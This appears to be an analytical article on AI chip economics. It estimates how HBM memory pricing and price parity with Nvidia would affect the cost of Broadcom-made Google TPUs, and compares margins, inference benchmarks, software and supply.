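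Investors reacted more strongly to Kuo's report. Broadcom's shares fell 11%, according to Seyfferth's *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (2026). 中财网's *谷歌砍博通2027年AI芯片大单 增长前景承压* (2026) put the fall at about 12% and noted that most analysts still recommended the shares. The reaction is understandable because Broadcom has so few customers. 박 reported that Citi, in August, expected Google and the companies that develop large language models to provide $90.3 billion, or 78%, of Broadcom's $116 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2027.

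Losing the memory business would reduce Broadcom's revenue far more than its profit. Suppose Broadcom charges $10,000 for its own work on a TPU, which costs it $5,000, and resells $8,000 of memory for $9,600. Its revenue is $19,600 per chip and its profit is $6,600. If the customer buys the memory, revenue falls by 49%, to $10,000, but profit falls by only 24%, to $5,000. Broadcom's profit margin would rise from 34% to 50%. It would also no longer need to pay memory deposits or risk being left with unused stacks.

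The cancellation of a million TPU 8i is more serious, because Broadcom would lose its payment for the chips as well as for the memory. The memory alone would have cost about $8.5 billion at TrendForce's average 2027 price, and Broadcom would have charged roughly $10 billion for it, close to 9% of its AI revenue forecast for the year. Broadcom could avoid the loss if Anthropic or another customer can take the chips and has the buildings to run them. Broadcom is due to report its next results on December 9.

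## What the price is worth in a TPU and against Nvidia

If Broadcom used to pay Samsung more for memory than Nvidia did, matching Nvidia's price would save it hundreds of dollars on each TPU, and perhaps more than a thousand at 2027 prices. A TPU in a finished rack costs around $25,000, so the saving would probably be a few per cent of that. This would help Google's chips compete, but Nvidia's profit on each processor is many times larger than the saving, and better software can change a chip's output by far more than a few per cent.

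### The saving per chip and per gigawatt

The saving depends on three numbers:

saving per chip = stacks per chip × price per stack × percentage gap closed

The price here is what Nvidia pays, and the gap is the percentage Broadcom used to pay above that. The gap is hypothetical because no source reports one. If Broadcom already paid the same price as Nvidia, the gap was zero and matching Nvidia's price saves Broadcom nothing.

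For example, suppose a chip has eight stacks, Nvidia's price is $700 a stack, and Broadcom had been paying 15% more, or $805. Parity would save Broadcom $105 a stack, or $840 a chip. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, one gigawatt can power about 667,000 chips. The saving would then be $560 million per gigawatt, or $2.8 billion for the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic plans to add in 2027.

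| Price per stack | Assumed gap | Saving per chip | Saving per gigawatt | Saving on 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 5% | $280 | $187 million | $0.9 billion |
| $700 | 15% | $840 | $560 million | $2.8 billion |
| $700 | 30% | $1,680 | $1.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| $2,100 | 5% | $840 | $560 million | $2.8 billion |
| $2,100 | 15% | $2,520 | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| $2,100 | 30% | $5,040 | $3.4 billion | $16.8 billion |

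The tripled price is high but has some support. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports that Bernstein expects the price of HBM4 to triple to the equivalent of $1,908 a stack in 2027. A 30% gap at $2,100 is much harder to believe, because Broadcom would have been paying $630 more per stack than Nvidia while being one of Samsung's largest customers.

The example also needs better inputs for the TPUs that Broadcom ships. TPU 8i does have eight stacks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), while the training chip, TPU 8t, has six. But both use HBM3E, and the $700 price was for HBM4. TrendForce's average HBM price is equivalent to $481 for a 36-gigabyte stack in 2026 and $1,066 in 2027. At the 2026 average, Ironwood's 24-gigabyte stacks would cost about $321 each.

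The figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip is too high for Ironwood. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) gives 10 megawatts for a group of 9,216 chips, or about 1.1 kilowatts each, and XPU.pub infers about 1 kilowatt. At ServeTheHome's figure, a gigawatt powers roughly 920,000 Ironwoods, or somewhat fewer if the 10 megawatts excludes some of the cooling. TPU 8i probably draws more power than Ironwood, so the table below keeps 1.5 kilowatts for it.

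| Chip and year of purchase | HBM per chip | Saving per chip at a 15% gap | Saving per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, 2026 | $2,568 | $385 | $355 million |
| TPU 8i, 2026 | $3,848 | $577 | $385 million |
| TPU 8i, 2027 | $8,528 | $1,279 | $853 million |

At 2027 prices, a 15% gap would be worth about $4.3 billion on 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i. This estimate may be too high, because TrendForce's average includes the more expensive HBM4. By the same prices, the memory in each chip costs $4,680 more in 2027 than in 2026, nearly four times what matching Nvidia's price would save.

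### Memory's share of the system

In September 2026, Nikhil Cherian, who heads supply-chain infrastructure at Google Cloud, told the SEMICON Taiwan trade fair that memory makes up more than 75% of the cost of an AI server's parts. The abstract for his talk, *Squeezing the Silicon*, counts HBM and advanced DRAM together. It doesn't identify the server or the memory prices, or explain whether the cost of a TPU includes Broadcom's profit. Cherian was asking memory makers to work more closely with Google, so he had a reason to emphasise how much it spends on their products.

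The figure is still plausible. Epoch AI estimated that HBM made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, with an outer range of 54 to 73%. If memory prices doubled and other costs stayed the same, that share would rise to 77%. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the chip, but a server also needs ordinary DRAM, and TrendForce expected contract prices for server DRAM to rise by around 270% in 2026. In February, before much of that increase, MediaTek chief executive Rick Tsai put memory at half the cost of a custom AI chip, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek CEO Flags Memory as One of XPU Bottlenecks* (2026).

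Memory seems to make up a much smaller share of the cost of Nvidia's newest system, though the figure isn't directly comparable with Google's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a rack with 72 Rubin processors costs a large cloud company about $7.8 million, including about $2 million, or 25%, for memory. That is a share of the price a customer pays, which includes Nvidia's profit, while Google's figure is a share of parts costs. The $2 million also appears to cover only low-power DRAM and flash storage, with the HBM seemingly included in the $55,000 price of each processor. Counting the rack's 576 HBM stacks at $700 each would raise memory to $2.4 million, or 31% of the total.

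Estimates of Nvidia's own costs differ widely too. TrendForce reported that the broker GF Securities expected memory to reach 29% of a $2.1 million parts bill for the same system, above the 20% Nvidia prefers. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the share at 62% for a Superchip, which combines two Rubin processors with a server processor. That estimate has no named author and seems to include the HBM of only one of the two Rubins. Adding the other Rubin's HBM raises the share to 67% if the total cost also left it out, or 75% if the total already included it.

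| Source of the estimate | Memory counted | Cost it is compared with | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, late 2025 | HBM | parts of an AI chip | 63% |
| Google, September 2026 | HBM and advanced DRAM | parts of an AI server | over 75% |
| Digital Citizen | HBM4 and low-power DRAM | parts of an Nvidia Superchip | 62%, or 67 to 75% corrected |
| GF Securities | not specified | parts of a Vera Rubin system | 29% |
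| Morgan Stanley | apparently DRAM and flash, without HBM | price of a Vera Rubin rack | 25% |

Google's 75% and Morgan Stanley's 25% therefore don't show that TPUs need three times as much memory as Nvidia's systems. The shares might be similar if they were measured the same way.

The value of parity also depends on which memory it covers. If memory is 75% of a server's parts cost and Broadcom had been paying 15% more than Nvidia for all of it, parity would cut the parts cost by about 10%. But HBM accounts for only a third of memory spending in Digital Citizen's corrected figures, so if parity covered only HBM, the parts cost would fall by less than 4%.

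The saving is a smaller share of the price customers pay, because that price covers more than parts. Patel and colleagues valued Anthropic's first 400,000 Ironwoods at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip. A saving of $385 per chip is 1.5% of that. For TPU 8i in 2027, the saving of $853 million per gigawatt is 2.4% of the $35 billion that investors paid for a gigawatt of TPUs in June 2026. The most extreme case in the first table, a 30% gap at $2,100 a stack, comes to just under 10%.

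### Nvidia's margin and Broadcom's

Nvidia could easily match a price cut of this size. According to Patel and colleagues, it charges about four times what its products cost to make, a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of roughly 75%. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin, costs about $6,400 to produce. At a 75% margin it would sell for $25,600. Taking $840 off that price would reduce the margin only to 74%.

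Nvidia's margin also makes memory more expensive for its customers. Epoch AI gives the example of the H200, which has 61 gigabytes more HBM than the H100. The extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000, but would add about $4,000 to the price if Nvidia applied its usual margin. Broadcom reportedly adds only 15 to 20% to the cost of HBM. If both companies paid $8,528 for the memory in one processor, at these markups Nvidia's customer would pay about $34,100 for that memory and Broadcom's would pay about $9,800 to $10,200. The difference of around $24,000 is nearly 20 times the $1,279 that price parity might save.

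Nvidia probably won't apply its full margin to memory this expensive, because $34,100 is 62% of a Rubin's $55,000 price. It may raise its prices, accept a lower margin or use less memory. But the comparison shows that Broadcom's customers could pay much less than Nvidia's customers for the same memory, even if Broadcom paid Samsung somewhat more. Customers who rent TPUs from Google also pay Google's margin, which reduces this advantage.

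Broadcom's margin on TPUs is not public. Patel and colleagues call it high but well below Nvidia's. On a $25,000 TPU, each percentage point of margin is worth $250, so Broadcom could cancel an $840 saving by raising its margin by 3.4 points. The price Google or Anthropic pays may therefore depend more on negotiations with Broadcom than on Broadcom's with Samsung.

Patel and colleagues argued in November 2025 that Nvidia competed by investing in its largest customers instead of cutting prices, because lower prices would reduce its margins and alarm its shareholders. They estimated that OpenAI had in effect saved about 30% on its Nvidia systems without using any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy them. A saving of a few per cent from cheaper memory would strengthen that threat only slightly.

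### What a token costs on each chip

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) published the first test of Ironwood in SemiAnalysis's benchmark for running AI models. It compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model with 397 billion weights. Each request contained about 8,000 tokens and asked for 1,000 in reply. All three chips calculated with 8-bit numbers, and the same chips both read the request and wrote the reply.

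| Measurement | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, with a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, with 256 requests at once | 5.41 seconds | 3.75 seconds | 2.40 seconds |

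Ironwood produced fewer tokens than Nvidia's chips at most speeds, but usually cost less per token because it was cheaper to own. At 20 tokens a second per user, it delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. The published ratios imply that Ironwood costs an outside customer about $1.21 an hour, compared with $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. But users waited longer for a reply to begin, and the B200 was cheaper at a median response time of around 30 seconds.

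Over five years of continuous use, the $840 saving from parity comes to 1.9 cents an hour, or 1.6% of Ironwood's hourly cost. If Broadcom passed on the whole saving, the cost of a million tokens at 100 tokens a second would fall from $0.181 to $0.178. Ironwood was already cheaper than the B200 in this test, and its advantage would grow only from 18.5% to about 20%.

The test favoured Ironwood in some respects. Ironwood cannot calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips can, and they stay ahead when they do, at some loss of quality. Nvidia also leads when operators use one group of chips to read questions and another to write answers, a method Google had not yet fully optimised for outside customers. With that method, Nvidia's 72-processor GB300 system delivered about 30% more per dollar at mid-range response times, even though the comparison used Google's own lower cost for the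 TPU. The hourly costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates, and actual contract prices may differ.

Patel and colleagues had earlier estimated a similar advantage. They put Ironwood's total cost of ownership per chip, including equipment, power and buildings, below that of Nvidia's GB200, by 44% for Google and by up to 30% for an outside customer. Training on the TPU would cost Anthropic the same as training on the newer GB300 if it used 19% of the TPU's peak arithmetic and 30% of the GB300's. If it used 40% of the TPU's, as they thought it could, training would cost 52% less than on the GB300. These utilisation rates are assumptions. Anthropic employs former Google engineers who know the TPU well, and a less experienced customer could easily lose the advantage.

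### Software

Software can matter far more than a memory discount. SemiAnalysis showed that three software techniques raised the output of a B300 running DeepSeek R1 from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000. In a separate test on Ironwood, with questions of about 1,000 tokens and answers of about 8,000, allocating memory more compactly raised output by 18%. A comparable reduction in cost per token would be worth several times the $840 in the example, and the operator could get it without negotiating with Samsung.

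TPUs are also more sensitive to a model's design than Nvidia's chips. Ironwood multiplies numbers in a grid 256 cells wide, while Nvidia's chips divide the work into smaller blocks. The attention calculations in Meta's Llama 3 8B use groups of 128 numbers, so they can fill at most half of the grid. Those in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss use groups of 64 and can fill only a quarter. Engineers can recover some of the loss by rewriting the software, but this may take weeks or longer for each model. The good result for Qwen3.5 followed hundreds of hours of such work, so it may not carry over to another model.

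Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, an open framework that has long worked best with Nvidia's software, CUDA. Google's earlier tools translated PyTorch programs into another framework, JAX, before running them on a TPU, which caused many problems. Their replacement, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch use a TPU directly. It was still in private testing in early September, and Google planned to release it as open source in October. Developers will still need specialised code for the best performance. ServeTheHome reports that existing TPU programs run on the eighth generation, but that programs written in Pallas, Google's language for such code, run fastest.

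### Buying a TPU outside Google's cloud

Google has rented out TPUs through its cloud since 2018, but Ironwood is the first generation that outside customers can also buy for their own data centres. Anthropic agreed to buy about 400,000 chips and rent 600,000, according to Patel and colleagues. Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, was to install and maintain the purchased chips in buildings supplied by two former cryptocurrency miners, TeraWulf and Cipher. Google promised to pay the rent if Fluidstack could not, because lenders hesitate to finance a long lease for a young company.

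Few customers could make such an arrangement. Nvidia has invested in many of the smaller cloud companies that might otherwise host TPUs, including CoreWeave and Nebius, which gives them a reason not to install a competitor's chips. The newest TPUs also reach outside customers later than the announcements suggest. Google Cloud has listed Ironwood as generally available but the more powerful TPU 8i Max only as "coming soon". Nvidia's processors are available from many more clouds and server makers, which is worth paying extra for if a customer wants to change providers.

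Supply also limits the effect of a lower price. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for its 3-nanometre chips for two years. They calculated that moving 5% of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers to AI would yield about 300,000 more Ironwoods or 100,000 more Rubins, if there were enough memory and packaging. When every chip already has a buyer, making it more cheaply mainly raises profits. A lower price would help Google take customers from Nvidia only if Broadcom and Google could also make more TPUs.

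### Nvidia's case for output per dollar

Nvidia responds to cheaper chips by arguing that customers should compare what a whole system produces for the money and power it uses. For example, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's Rubin costs its owner $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. Yet Rubin's tokens were about a third cheaper at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, because each processor produced nearly three times as many. At 200 tokens a second, they were two-thirds cheaper.

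These results come from CoreWeave, which tested an early Rubin rack with DeepSeek R1, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. The Ironwood test used a different model and settings, so comparing the two tests would not settle whether Rubin beats a TPU. The results do show that a chip can cost almost twice as much per hour and still be the better purchase.

Output per unit of power may matter even more, because many customers are limited more by electricity than by money. Hock Tan has said that an AI lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. At that rate, a system that produced 2% more from the same power would bring in another $600 million a year. In the example of a 15% gap at $700 a stack, parity saves $560 million per gigawatt, but only once. So even a small efficiency advantage could outweigh the benefit of parity.

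For TPU 8i, Google chose a cheaper and slower generation of memory than Nvidia uses. At 2026 contract prices, eight stacks of HBM3E cost about $880 to $2,080 less than eight of HBM4, so this choice could save more than closing a 15% price gap would. But Rubin reads its memory at 22 terabytes a second, compared with 8.6 for TPU 8i. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin also has roughly three times the raw arithmetic performance of the new TPUs per chip. Ibarra and colleagues expect TPU 8i to compete with Rubin anyway, because it can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers and has a faster network between chips, but they had not tested it by September.
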